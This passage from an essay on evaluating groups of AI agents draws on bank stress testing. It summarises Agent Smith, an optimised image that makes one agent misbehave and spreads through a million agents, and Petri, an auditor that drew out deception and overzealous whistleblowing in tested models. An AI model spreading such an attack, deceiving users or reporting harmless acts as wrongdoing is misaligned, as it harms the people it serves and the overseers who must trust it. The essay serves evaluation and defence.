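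Two agents can also rank differently in a group than they do alone. In the same group of five, an agent that cheats 20% of the time alone but 90% of the time after a bad example would average 43%, while one that cheats 30% of the time whatever it sees would average 30%. So an evaluator needs to know how an agent responds to others as well as how it behaves alone. The evaluator can measure part of this without running a group, by giving a single agent a record with a planted cheat, or a delivery that falls short, and watching what it does next.

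That shortcut covers only reactions the evaluator has thought of. The OpenAI agents that met on a message board formed a group that the test's designers had not planned for, and no planted record would have revealed how the agents would divide up the work.

### Agents that have never met

Developers will find it easiest to test a group of copies of their own agent. Copies tend to follow the same conventions, which can hide a failure that appears as soon as a different agent joins.

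Suppose a hospital runs short of doses and two others, A and B, could help. One developer's agents follow the convention that the nearest hospital sends the doses, and another's follow the convention that the hospital with the most stock does. Either convention works if everyone shares it, so testing each agent with copies of itself would show no failures. Now suppose A is nearest but uses the second developer's agent, while B has the most stock but uses the first developer's. Each agent leaves it to the other, and nobody sends doses. If B is nearest and A has the most stock, both send them. If the nearest hospital is also the best stocked in half of all shortages, and the other two cases are equally common, this mixed pair responds correctly only half the time. In a quarter of shortages, the patients get no help.

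Zero-shot coordination is the ability to work with a partner without having practiced together. Hammond and colleagues include a case study of failures of this ability in driving, where two cars need to agree on who gives way without time to discuss it. They recommend testing agents with varied partners and checking how well test results match what happens in real use.

Evaluators could add a check from the British exercise, in which the Bank of England compared what firms expected others to do with what those others said they would do. Banks that trade through clearing houses, for example, had to estimate how much extra collateral the clearing houses would demand, and the median estimate was nine times the clearing houses' own figure. Before every step, an evaluator can ask each hospital agent what it expects the others to do, then compare the forecast with what they actually do. A wrong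 forecast is a warning even if the run ends well, because the agents may only have been lucky. Asking could change what an agent does, so the evaluator should also run the test without the questions.

The evaluator can't test every group. If each of eight hospitals uses an agent from one of six developers, there are 1,287 possible mixes, without counting differences in instructions or in which hospital gets which agent. A random sample would give a fair idea of the average result but could easily miss the few mixes that fail badly, such as seven agents that double their orders and one that doesn't.

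## Reverse stress testing: starting from the failure

An evaluator who cannot test all 1,287 mixes of agents can start from a failure and look for the mixes that cause it. Bank regulators call this a reverse stress test. It starts with a bad outcome, such as a given loss of capital, and looks for plausible scenarios that would produce it, whereas an ordinary stress test starts with a scenario and calculates the loss.

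### Origins in the 2008 crisis

A finance industry group recommended reverse stress tests in August 2008, a month before Lehman Brothers failed. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, took up the idea in its *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision*, published in May 2009. It advised banks to start from an outcome such as insolvency and ask what events could lead to it. According to the Committee, most senior managers had seen little value in this before the crisis because the events seemed unlikely. Yet a bank with a large holding of complex credit products could have asked what would make them all lose value at once, and whether its hedges would still work if hardly anyone was trading.

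The UK made reverse stress testing compulsory for banks and insurers from December 2010. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which now supervises UK banks, has kept the requirement. Its rulebook's *Reverse stress testing* requires a firm to test its business plan "to failure". A plan fails when the market loses confidence in the firm and it can no longer do business, which may happen well before the firm runs out of money.

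The Financial Services Authority, which wrote the rule, explained how to apply it in *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011). A firm should begin with many scenarios and discard those it would survive by using the remedies it already has, such as selling a business. From the rest, it should pick the most likely, which it could do by ranking them without giving probabilities. Then it should look for better remedies or change its business plan.

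### The most plausible way to lose $6 billion

Ranking works for a handful of written scenarios, but a computer searching through millions needs an exact definition of "most plausible". The usual one comes from Glasserman, Kang and Kang (2013), in *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood*. Among all scenarios z that cause a loss of at least ℓ, it picks the one with the highest probability density f:

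maximise f(z), subject to loss(z) ≥ ℓ

Suppose a bank is exposed to two shocks, a fall in house prices (x) and a rise in unemployment (y). Both are measured in standard deviations, so 0 means normal conditions and 1 is a move of typical size. The shocks tend to occur together, with a correlation of 0.5. The bank loses 2x + y billion dollars, and the target loss is $6 billion.

Many combinations reach the target. To compare them, we need a measure of how unusual each one is, and the standard choice is the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far a combination lies from normal conditions, allowing for the way the shocks usually move together. For two standardised shocks with correlation ρ, the distance d satisfies

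d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

With a correlation of 0.5, the squared distance is (x² − xy + y²) ÷ 0.75. If both shocks equal 2, the distance is 2.31. If house prices worsen by 2 while unemployment improves by 2, the distance is 4, because the two tend to worsen or improve together. When the shocks follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), plausibility falls as the distance grows, so the most plausible scenario has the smallest distance.

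The bank loses exactly $6 billion when y = 6 − 2x. Putting this into the formula gives

d² = (7x² − 30x + 36) ÷ 0.75

which is smallest when x = 30 ÷ 14 ≈ 2.14. Then y ≈ 1.71, and the distance is about 2.27.

| House-price shock (x) | Unemployment shock (y) | Distance | Plausibility compared with the best scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.14 | 1.71 | 2.27 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.31 | 91% |
| 3 | 0 | 3.46 | 3% |
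| 0 | 6 | 6.93 | About 1 in 2 billion |

All four scenarios cost the bank $6 billion. The most plausible one puts more weight on house prices, since the bank is more exposed to them, but it also includes a large rise in unemployment, which usually accompanies a fall in house prices. Someone who stressed house prices alone would get the scenario in the third row and conclude that a $6 billion loss was far less plausible than it is.

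The distance is easy to misread as a probability. The chance of losing at least $6 billion in this example is about 1.2%. Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026), in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, suggest a different score, the chance of any shock at least as far from normal as the chosen scenario. Here that chance is 7.6%, because it also counts shocks that would make the bank money. The score also depends on the number of variables, so adding eight that have no effect on the bank would raise it to 88%, though the chance of losing at least $6 billion would not change.

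A bank can also search in the other direction, by deciding how implausible a scenario it will consider and then finding the worst loss within that limit. With a limit of 2.27, it gets the same scenario and the same $6 billion loss. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) took this approach and proposed a measure of plausibility under which adding variables doesn't distort the worst loss.

### Curved losses, separate failures and thin data

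The simple solution assumes that losses grow in a straight line. Suppose instead that each shock makes the other more damaging, because people who lose their jobs default more often when they can't sell their homes for enough to repay the loan. If the loss is 2x + y + xy, the nearest failure is at about x = 1.43 and y = 1.29, a distance of 1.58. That scenario is nearly four times as plausible as the one from the straight-line formula. Feedback between banks, such as forced sales, can compound losses in the same way.

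A bank may also fail in several separate ways. Suppose a bank fails if interest rates rise by 2.4 standard deviations, because its bonds lose value, or fall by 2.3, because it earns less on its loans. The method identifies only the fall, because it is slightly more plausible. But the rise accounts for 43% of the chance of failure, and a bank that prepared only for falling rates would still be exposed to it.

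Averaging the two is worse, because the result in this example is a fall in rates of about 0.3 standard deviations, which would barely hurt the bank. Glasserman and colleagues estimate the most plausible scenario from the average of past conditions in which losses were large. Their theory excludes cases like this one by assuming that losses and market movements share one of three well-behaved joint distributions, but a real bank can't be sure that it meets the assumption.

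Hurlin and colleagues propose reporting every failure that is nearly as plausible as the most plausible one, however different the scenarios look. With a cutoff at 78% of the highest plausibility, the bank in the example would see both the rise and the fall. *Systematic Scenario Selection* (Flood and Korenko, 2013) instead spreads scenarios across the whole range of plausible conditions, as a middle way between ordinary and reverse testing. This makes it harder to overlook a whole region, although a widely spaced grid can still miss a small one.

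Sparse data are a harder problem. The method of Glasserman and colleagues uses only past periods in which the loss was at least as large as the target. If a loss of that size has a 1.2% chance of occurring in any quarter, 40 years of records will contain about two examples. *Extreme value techniques for stress scenario selection under elliptical symmetry and beyond* (Zhou and Nolde, 2025) extends the method with extreme value theory, which uses the pattern of fairly large losses to estimate what larger ones would look like. That helps if the pattern continues, but the Basel Committee warned after 2008 that statistical relationships tend to break down in a crisis. If the correlation between the two shocks rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of losing $6 billion would rise from 1.2% to 2.0%, even if the bank's loans stayed the same.

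### What the official scenarios missed at Silicon Valley Bank

US regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on March 10, 2023. It had $212 billion of assets and served mainly technology and life sciences companies. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, the bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, when interest rates were very low. It invested its new deposits mostly in long-term securities. When rates rose in 2022, those securities lost value, and the bank's customers began to withdraw money as the technology boom faded.

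On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities and planned to raise capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after. Together, the two amounts were about 85% of the bank's deposits. Most of the deposits were above the government insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money before others did.

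Fortune (2023) reported that the bank had never taken the Federal Reserve's stress test because it had grown too recently to be included in 2022. But the test would probably not have exposed the problem. CU Times (2023) reported that the scenarios had almost always combined a recession with sharply falling short-term interest rates, except in 2013 and 2015. Barr (2023), in *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing*, traced this to the requirement that the scenario include unemployment of at least 10% and a steep fall in house prices. In the past, such conditions have come with low inflation and falling rates.

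A bank might have $10 billion of capital and $100 billion of bonds that lose about 5% of their value for each percentage point that interest rates rise. A reverse test with a target loss of $10 billion would show that a two-point rise is enough to cause it, even without a recession. In an official scenario where rates fell by two points, the same bonds would gain about $10 billion.

Mises Wire, a commentary site, argued that Silicon Valley Bank would likely have passed the 2022 test easily. Its tier 1 capital ratio was 14.9%, compared with 14.1% for the tested banks combined, and it had more of its money in bonds than in loans. Nobody has run the bank through the test, but the judgement is sound given what the scenario contained.

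Adding a scenario with rising rates would not have been enough. The Federal Reserve tried an extra market shock with higher inflation, and the banks generally lost less on trading than in the main shock. But that exercise did not count falls in the value of bonds that a bank still holds, and these unrealised losses frightened Silicon Valley Bank's depositors. The bank might have done better to start from a run and ask which depositors could withdraw their money within two days, what news would make them do so, and what the bank would lose by selling bonds to pay them.

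This is easier to see in hindsight, and the danger was not well hidden. Kupiec (2023) told the US Senate that the bank's ordinary regulatory reports were enough to show it was probably insolvent at market prices by early March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had noticed several of the weaknesses but were slow to make the bank fix them. A reverse test might have made the danger clearer, but someone would still have had to act on it. Fox Business' *Fed exploring ways to speed up bank oversight, strengthen stress tests* reported that, after the 2023 failures, Barr said such a test could be useful.

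### 110 banks design their own crises

The ECB ran a reverse test on a much larger scale in 2026. It asked each of 110 banks to design a geopolitical crisis that would lower its capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points, for example from 15% to 12%.

The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) explains the choice of target. Over the last 15 to 20 years, the median fall among EU banking sectors that lost capital in a given year was about 225 to 250 basis points, so the target was somewhat harsher than a typical bad year. About 20% of the banks chose a higher target.

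Hurlin and colleagues designed their method with this exercise in mind, but their formula lowers the capital ratio by 3% of its own value. For a bank with a ratio of 15%, that is only 0.45 percentage points. Without a correction, the formula will produce crises far milder than the ones the ECB asked for.

Each bank wrote a scenario and used its own models to work out the effects. It had to consider how a crisis would reach it through financial markets, the wider economy, and threats to safety and security, such as cyberattacks. Banks could assume that central banks would change interest rates, but not that governments would provide new support. They also had to say what they would do to limit the damage.

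The banks imagined a wide range of crises. Common triggers included military conflict, broken supply chains, energy shortages, sanctions and political instability. About a quarter of the banks mentioned a conflict in the Middle East, including a closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Others described an escalation of the war in Ukraine, a trade conflict between China and the United States, or tensions around Taiwan. Most expected to lose capital mainly through bad loans or lower interest income. When asked about operational problems, 86 banks named cyberattacks, and 57 put them first.

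That variety is the best argument for the method. A common scenario would have covered only one of these crises and might have missed the one that mattered most to a particular bank. It would also have given all 110 banks the same target to prepare for.

The exercise also exposed weaknesses in the banks' own testing. Some scenarios had little connection to the bank's most vulnerable loans. In a few cases, the models projected that loan losses would shrink when they should have grown. Some banks needed shocks that were extreme by historical standards to lose 300 basis points. Such a bank may be very safe, or its models may be too insensitive to shocks. To find out which, a supervisor would have to run the same shock through another model.

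Many banks also handled the link between capital and cash badly. Every bank imagined a large loss of capital, but the median liquidity coverage ratio fell only from 186% to 163%, well above the 100% minimum, and several banks projected no meaningful strain on their liquidity. A bank that assumes its depositors will stay calm after it loses a fifth of its capital leaves out the part of the crisis most likely to make it fail. Silicon Valley Bank failed this way, when a loss on its bonds set off a run.

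The banks' remedies looked more workable for a single bank than for many banks acting at once. According to the ECB, 59% of the banks planned to suspend or cut dividends, 40% to sell assets and 22% to raise capital. Cutting a dividend works whatever other banks do, but selling loans is harder when 40 other banks are selling too. The ECB (2026) criticised some banks for assuming that they could sell loans or raise capital at ambitious prices during a crisis.

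### Can a bank choose a convenient crisis?

The supervisor fixes the size of the loss, but a bank that writes its own scenario is tempted to choose a crisis so far-fetched that nobody expects the bank to do anything about it. Suppose a bank would lose 3 points of capital in either a local property crash, which might happen once in 30 years, or a war between distant countries, which might happen once in 300 years. If the bank submits the war, it seems safer and avoids awkward questions about its property loans.

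Silicon Valley Bank's managers behaved similarly with their own tests. According to the Federal Reserve's review, the bank repeatedly failed its internal liquidity test from July 2022. Managers began arranging more funding, but they also switched to less conservative assumptions. A few months earlier, when the bank's exposure to interest rates had exceeded an internal limit, they had changed the model's assumptions about deposits instead of reducing the risk. If the same people had written a reverse stress test, they could easily have chosen a reassuring failure scenario.

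The formal method partly answers the objection, since it requires the most plausible failure, not just any failure. In the earlier example, a bank that submitted a house-price shock of 3 and no rise in unemployment would be choosing a scenario only 3% as plausible as the best one, and a supervisor could show this. *A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios* (2019) describes a similar check for investors, in which a computer measures how extreme a proposed scenario is and, if necessary, suggests a more plausible version. But a bank that also supplies the loss model can hide a weakness in that model. The ECB also left banks more room for choice by asking each for the crisis most relevant and material to its own business, rather than the likeliest one.

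Supervisors can also compare banks. If nine lenders with similar property loans all name a property crash as the event that would make them fail, and a tenth names only a distant war, the tenth should explain why. Comparison works less well when every bank overlooks the same risk, as many seem to have done with liquidity. The supervisor then needs to search for failures itself, with its own model.

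The ECB also gave banks less reason to cheat by saying it would not use the results to change its capital guidance. Serious deficiencies can still count against a bank in the yearly supervisory review and affect its binding capital requirement. This seems a sensible compromise, because if a convenient scenario directly lowered a bank's capital requirement, most banks would learn to write one and the exercise would reveal little. A supervisor looking for weaknesses can tolerate some convenient answers, especially when a bad answer is itself evidence of poor risk management.

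### Searching for failures among agents

The evaluator of the eight hospital agents can define an unacceptable joint outcome in the same way. It could be that patients at any one hospital miss more than 100 doses in a month, even though the wholesaler's deliveries and the hospitals' stocks could have covered everyone. Requiring that supply was sufficient excludes trivial scenarios, such as a month without any deliveries.

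The evaluator then searches over situations, mixes of agents and messages. Trying everything is out of reach. With 1,287 mixes, ten sizes of delivery cut and 20 opening messages, there are 257,400 combinations, and running each 20 times would take more than five million runs. A computer can search more cheaply:

1. Run a few hundred varied scenarios and record how many doses patients missed in each.
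2. Keep the worst ones and make small changes to them, such as swapping an agent or rewording a message.
3. Run the new versions and repeat until the unacceptable outcome occurs.
4. Remove one feature at a time to see which are needed, and rerun what remains to check that the failure wasn't a fluke.

Evaluators often learn the most from the last step. Suppose the search finds that hospitals run short when deliveries are cut by 20%, six agents double their orders after a shortfall, and a false rumour spreads that deliveries will stop. If the evaluator removes the delivery cut and the hospitals still run short, the problem is how the agents react to rumours. A test that always began with a factory closure would have hidden this. The evaluator can also add the failure to the regular set of tests.

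Aviation engineers have automated this kind of search for years. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, tested a prototype of a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They rewarded a program for steering a simulation towards a near-collision and penalised it for every improbable event it used. The program found encounters in which the aircraft nearly collided despite the system's advice. This method is very close to the bankers' formula, but it searches for a likely path to failure instead of a likely economic shock.

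For language models, the searcher can be another language model. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) gives an AI auditor a short instruction in plain English, such as to find out whether a model will deceive its user. The auditor invents a situation, simulates the users and tools, and can go back and try a different approach when one fails. Another model scores the transcripts. In a first trial with 111 instructions and 14 models, the auditor brought out deception and other misconduct. It also found a case that a person writing tests by hand might never have thought of, in which models tried to report wrongdoing when the supposed offence was harmless, such as releasing clean water into the sea.

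*Petri* examined one model at a time, so its results provide little evidence about failures that arise between agents. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) searched for a message that would make a whole group fail. It used optimisation to construct an image that made an agent misbehave and pass the image on. In simulations with up to a million agents that chatted in pairs, one infected agent was enough to spread the misbehaviour to almost all the others. The agents all ran on the same model, which makes this kind of spread much easier, and that model is now old. A similar search over groups that run a mix of models would show how much the variety protects them.

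A search that finds no severe failure is weak evidence of safety. It may have been too short, or it may have moved towards a mild failure and missed a severe one elsewhere, just as the bank's calculation identified a fall in interest rates and missed the rise. Evaluators can start several searches from very different scenarios and plant a known failure to see whether the search finds it.

### Estimating how often rare failures happen

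Finding a failure doesn't show how often it will happen. When failures are rare, estimating their rate by repeating the test takes many runs. To be reasonably confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 runs without a single failure.

One way to save runs is to simulate the dangerous conditions more often than they really occur and correct for this afterwards. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Each failure counts with a weight:

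weight = how often the conditions really occur ÷ how often they occur in the test

Suppose severe delivery delays happen in 1% of months, and the hospital agents fail in 5% of those months and never otherwise. The true failure rate is 0.05%, so 2,000 ordinary runs would produce about one failure. If the evaluator puts severe delays in half of the 2,000 runs, about 50 of them fail. Each failure gets a weight of 1% ÷ 50% = 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02 ÷ 2,000 = 0.05%. This estimate is far more precise than one from ordinary runs. The 1,000 runs without severe delays give the evaluator some chance of noticing failures unrelated to delays.

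A second method, called splitting, involves copying agents in the middle of a run. Suppose stocks drop to a worrying level in 10% of runs. The evaluator saves each of those runs at that point and continues it many times. If 10% of the continuations reach a critical level, and 10% of those continued from the critical level end in missed doses, the overall failure rate is 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%. With 200 runs at each stage, the evaluator sees about 20 cases per stage, whereas 600 complete runs would probably produce one failure or none. Splitting doesn't help with failures that come without warning, such as an agent suddenly canceling every order.

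A third approach extrapolates from small tests to large-scale use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated, for each of a set of requests, the probability that a model would respond with a particular harmful behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grew in a regular way as the number of requests increased, so they could use a small test to forecast the worst cases among up to a thousand times as many requests. The method draws on extreme value theory, as Zhou and Nolde's does for banks, and has the same weakness. It assumes that real use will resemble the test, only on a larger scale, and a group of agents that starts to behave differently once it reaches a certain size would break that assumption.

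### No agreed measure of plausibility

All these estimates depend on how likely the conditions are. If severe delivery delays happen in 3% of months instead of 1%, the true failure rate in the example is 0.15%, three times the estimate. The hospitals may have delivery records to check that figure against. But nobody has records of how often a set of agents from six developers receives a false rumour, or how the agents word it when they pass it on. There is no agreed measure of how plausible such a scenario is.

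The aviation engineers could penalise improbable events because they had a statistical model of how aircraft fly. Bankers can calculate a Mahalanobis distance because house prices and unemployment are numbers with a long history. An evaluator could use the same distance for delivery cuts and stock levels, but not for messages, because they have no standard deviation.

The probability that a language model assigns to a message is a poor substitute. It falls with every added word, so if each word has a 20% chance of following the ones before it, an ordinary message of 100 words has a probability of about 1 in 10⁷⁰. Adjusting for length helps, but the result still mostly measures how typical the wording is. "Deliveries stop tomorrow" is a very natural sentence, but its probability as text doesn't measure how often someone will send it when it is false.

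An evaluator could also start from a real month of orders and messages and prefer the failure that needs the fewest changes. This keeps scenarios realistic, but it treats a misplaced decimal point and a coordinated fraud as one change each. Pharmacists could also rank the scenarios by likelihood, as the UK regulator let banks do. They would know a good deal about delivery delays but much less about how unfamiliar agents communicate.

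Likelihood is even harder to judge for deliberate attacks. The image in *Agent Smith* would practically never arise by accident, so any estimate based on ordinary use would put its probability near zero. Once someone has a reason to send it, its likelihood depends on how much the attacker gains and how hard the image is to make. An evaluator could therefore keep two lists, one of accidents ranked by likelihood and one of attacks ranked by difficulty.

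Implausible scenarios also distort the agents' behaviour, because agents can more easily recognise them as tests. A search that rewards only damage will drift towards such scenarios, so it may miss real weaknesses or turn up failures that are rarer in real use. Until there is a better measure of plausibility, an evaluator can rebuild each failure in the most ordinary setting that still produces it, then ask people who run hospital pharmacies whether it could happen on a normal working day.

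## Who runs the test and what depends on the result

How far anyone can trust a stress test result depends on who produced it and what that party stood to lose. In the ECB's reverse test, each bank designed its own crisis scenario and calculated its own losses, so it could make itself look safer than it was. In the Federal Reserve's annual test, the regulator does both. A US bank can't change the calculation, but the result sets its capital requirement, so the bank has good reason to adjust the loans and hedges that the calculation uses.

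### Two ways to divide the work

The Federal Reserve runs every bank through the same equations, so the results are comparable and no bank can skew them by adjusting its own model. In the EU-wide test, a bank that lends to shipowners can use a model built on its own record of those loans, which may fit the bank better than an industry average.

A bank can also choose a model that makes shipowners look safe. *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny on banks' risk-taking* (Kok, Müller and Pancaro, 2019) repeats a common description of the European test as a "beauty contest", in which every bank wants to look sturdier than its peers. It also explains how ECB supervisors challenge banks' projections, comparing them with their own model and with figures from similar banks in three rounds over several months. Supervisors flag large differences, and the bank must accept their view or explain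 the difference.

For example, a bank might project a 2% loss on its business loans when the ECB's model gives 3.5% and similar banks report 3%. If the bank can show that governments guarantee many of those loans, its figure may stand. If it still has no convincing explanation in the last round, it has to accept the supervisors' view. In 2025 the ECB also sent staff on short visits to banks to check their projections, according to its *Frequently asked questions on the 2025 stress test of euro area banks* (2025).

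Both the European and US tests combine supervisors' projections with the industry's. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2026) plans for banks to still run most of the 2027 test, but with supervisors' projections for interest and fee income. The new US revenue model instead relies on the industry's own estimates for fees.

### Did European banks adjust their models?

The best-known evidence that banks adjust their own models in their favor comes from *Modeling Your Stress Away* (2018), by the Federal Reserve economists Niepmann and Stebunovs. They studied 50 banks that took both the 2014 and 2016 EU-wide tests. The banks' models are private, but the European Banking Authority publishes each bank's projected loss rates by country, loan type and year. For each test, Niepmann and Stebunovs used these rates to estimate how each bank's projected losses responded to economic growth, unemployment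 and inflation.

Having an approximate model for each bank and year made it possible to swap models and estimate, for instance, the losses banks would have projected in 2016 with their 2014 models. The table gives total projected loan losses in the severe scenario.

| | 2014 scenario and loans | 2016 scenario and loans |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 models | €254 billion | €237 billion |
| 2016 models | €387 billion | €179 billion |

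Each set of models gives lower losses than the other for the test in which the banks used it. This looks more like banks tailoring their models to each test than becoming more optimistic overall, which would have made the 2016 models give lower losses in both columns.

The pattern also appears at individual banks. Model changes reduced projected losses most at the banks that stood to lose most from the change of scenario, by roughly enough to cancel the scenario's effect. This link was stronger for countries that made up a larger share of a bank's lending, where an adjustment would most improve the bank's overall result.

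After adjusting for changes in loan risk, the new models reduced the average bank's losses by 1.7% of its CET1 capital. For a bank with a capital ratio of 12%, that is a modest 0.2 percentage points or so. For the ten banks that gained most, the reduction averaged 15% of capital, or 1.8 points at the same ratio.

Part of the link between scenarios and models could be an artefact of how they are measured. Both measures use an estimate of the losses that a bank's 2014 model gives for the 2016 scenario, but one adds it and the other subtracts it. If that estimate is too high, the bank will seem both to face a harsher scenario and to have cut its losses by changing its model. Niepmann and Stebunovs got similar results with a measure of model changes that doesn't use this estimate, so the artefact is less likely to explain the whole pattern.

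Investors' reactions provide separate evidence. In the two days after the 2016 results came out, share prices rose more at banks whose new models had reduced their projected losses more. The price of insurance against those banks' default also rose, although that result is statistically weak. Investors seem to have expected lower capital requirements, which benefit shareholders and leave the banks' lenders with less protection. If they had thought the banks' loans were safer, the insurance should have become cheaper.

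### Banks' choices or supervisors' corrections

The published figures already reflect supervisors' challenges to the banks, so Niepmann and Stebunovs can't separate the changes a bank made on its own from those it negotiated with supervisors. Kok (2018), in *Discussion Modelling Your Stress Away*, could come closer to separating them because the ECB has the banks' first submissions. He confirmed the main result on the final figures of 85 banks. He also ran four versions of the analysis on the first submissions. The effect was clear and larger in two versions and statistically indistinguishable from zero in the other two.

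Kok also tried a stricter definition of tailoring, which counted only changes in how strongly a bank's losses respond to the economy. The effect was borderline with the original economic variables. It disappeared with five other sets of variables, and with one of those it clearly reversed. He was sympathetic to the idea of strategic behaviour but doubted that the study could support strong conclusions.

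The 2016 models also predicted actual loan losses from 2013 to 2016 about as well as the 2014 models did, or slightly better. But Europe had no crisis in those years like the one in the scenario, and a model that is accurate in ordinary years can still underestimate losses in a severe recession. The evidence makes tailoring likely at some banks, but the 15% figure is too uncertain to use as a measure of how much tests run by banks typically understate losses.

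The supervisors' challenge may do some good beyond correcting the figures. Kok and colleagues compared 63 banks in the 2016 test with 69 smaller banks outside it. Between 2015 and 2017, the tested banks lowered the average risk weight of their exposures by about 4.2 percentage points more than the other banks did. For a bank with €100 billion of loans, that difference equals €4.2 billion in risk-weighted assets. Risk weights also fell where regulators' rules set them, so the banks' changes to their own models can't explain the whole drop.

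Some of the same researchers report in a World Bank blog post that the half of the tested banks that received more scrutiny cut their risk by 5.6 points more than the other half. But supervisors push hardest at the banks where they find the most problems, and those banks may have had the most risk to shed anyway. A fairer test would assign extra reviewers to some banks at random.

### How the US result became a requirement

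Until 2020, the Federal Reserve could block a bank's payments to shareholders for poor planning even if its numbers were fine. This let supervisors act on problems that no equation measured, such as a bank not knowing which of its businesses would lose money in a recession.

Banks considered this judgment subjective and complained that they had to hold back capital because they couldn't predict the outcome. Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave a different reason for reform. In *Statement by Vice Chair for Supervision Quarles* (2020), he said that the tests and the ordinary requirements had developed in parallel and partly duplicated each other.

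The stress capital buffer merged the stress test with banks' ongoing capital requirements. The quantitative pass or fail disappeared, and so did the objection to poor planning, which examiners now handle in their normal reviews. The buffer is stricter in one respect, because it applies every day. Under the old system, as Cleary Gottlieb notes, a bank could let its capital slip between tests.

Lael Brainard, then a Federal Reserve governor, dissented. She estimated that the rule would reduce required CET1 capital by $60 billion, or 5%, and could lead banks to reduce the capital they actually held by $120 billion, or 10%, according to regreport.info's *Fed sets final rule for 'stress capital buffer,' issues 2020 CCAR instructions* (2020). The new requirement was lighter partly because the buffer covers one year of dividends, whereas banks previously had to set aside capital for nine quarters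 of planned dividends and buybacks.

### Barr's proposal to separate them

In September 2025, Barr proposed that the Federal Reserve keep testing banks and publishing each one's results, but set their buffers through ordinary regulation instead of basing them on the results. Most banks outside the largest and most interconnected group would have a buffer of 2.5%, the present floor. Large trading banks would need more, perhaps through a requirement tied to the risks in their trading.

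If no requirement depended on the test results, the Board would have no legal reason to publish the models and scenarios for comment. It could change them quickly and use several scenarios a year. If the results showed over time that the fixed requirements were too low or too high, the Board could revise them through normal rulemaking.

Barr acknowledges that capital requirements would fit each bank less well. Suppose two banks each have $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, and the present formula gives a cautious lender a buffer of 3.1% and a trading bank 6.5%. A single buffer of 4.8% would keep the total the same, but the lender would hold $1.7 billion more than it would based on its own test, and the trading bank $1.7 billion less. A requirement tied to trading would narrow the gap but not close it. In exceptional cases, Barr would let the Board use its judgment as well as the test to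 order an individual bank to hold more.

The present formula rewards a bank for cutting its projected fall, whether by gaming the test or by dropping dangerous loans. A fixed buffer removes both rewards, but banks would then be under pressure to game whatever measure sets the new requirement. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite research on German banks that set risk weights with their own models, which underestimated how often borrowers would default.

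The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued the Federal Reserve, rejected Barr's plan. Sarah Flowers, the institute's head of capital advocacy, told Banking Dive that the plan would "abandon" the move towards transparency. She called it poor policy and said it was inconsistent with the law and with the Board's commitments to the public and a federal court.

The point about commitments is strong because the Board had already announced that it would publish the models. The legal point is weaker against this plan because the banks' main argument applies only to a test that sets a binding requirement. Flowers also doesn't explain in the statement how a published test would resist gaming. In September 2026 the Board kept the link and opened the models to comment, so nobody will soon learn how Barr's version would have worked.

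The ECB already does something in between. It first places each bank in a band according to its projected fall in capital, and supervisors then use their judgment to set the bank's capital guidance, normally within that band. The guidance is only a recommendation, but the quality and punctuality of the bank's work during the test can affect its binding capital requirement. A bank therefore risks more by submitting careless figures than it would if only the final number counted. Banks still seem to have tailored their models to the 2016 test, which Niepmann and Stebunovs studied, even though its consequences were softer than those of the 2014 test, which had a pass mark.

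### A test without an automatic penalty

If a bad result has no direct consequences for a bank, its managers might ignore the test. *Disciplining digital risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility using a cybersecurity test that the ECB ran in 2024. In the scenario, an attacker had got into a bank's critical computer systems, and the bank had to restore its main operations from backups. All 109 banks answered a 395-item questionnaire. Supervisors checked the answers of 28 banks more closely and required those banks to carry out a live recovery.

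The ECB did not calculate capital losses or set a pass mark, and it kept each bank's results confidential. It also promised that the results would not directly affect its capital guidance.

Abidi and colleagues estimated how much each bank would be expected to spend on cybersecurity, given its size, finances and exposure to attacks. They called a bank a laggard if it had spent less than expected in 2020 and 2021, relative to the median bank. After the ECB announced the test in March 2023, spending roughly doubled at the laggards and rose by about 15% at the others. After adjusting for other differences, they put the laggards' extra increase at 81%.

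This suggests that banks respond to a test even without an automatic penalty, but the study has two limitations. Every bank took the test, so there is no untested group for comparison. And banks that spend unusually little for two years will often spend more later even without a test. The gap between the groups did not start to close before the announcement, which counts against that explanation but doesn't rule it out.

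Abidi and colleagues attribute the increase to close supervision. In one comparison, laggards under heavy scrutiny raised their spending by about 90% relative to their peers, against 21% for those under light scrutiny. But when the researchers grouped banks by the seriousness of the weaknesses that supervisors had found, the figures were 96% and 80%. The 21% and 80% estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, but they were also too imprecise to show that scrutiny made the difference.

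Higher spending does not necessarily make a bank safer. Laggards reported fewer significant attacks afterwards, relative to the other banks, but they may have become more reluctant to report them. They did not clearly get faster than their peers at detecting attacks or recovering from them. A bank that wants to satisfy a supervisor can buy security software faster than it can learn to restore its systems.

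Although the test carried no automatic penalty, each bank's confidential findings went into its yearly supervisory review, where serious weaknesses could eventually raise its binding capital requirement. The study therefore supports tests without an automatic penalty, but it can't show what banks would do if nobody had the power to act on the findings.

### Who tests AI agents

AI developers mostly test their own models, just as European banks run their own stress tests, and for some of the same reasons. Developers know how they trained a model, can see its internal activity and can test versions that outsiders never get. Outside evaluators usually know less about the model, though they also have less to gain from a good result.

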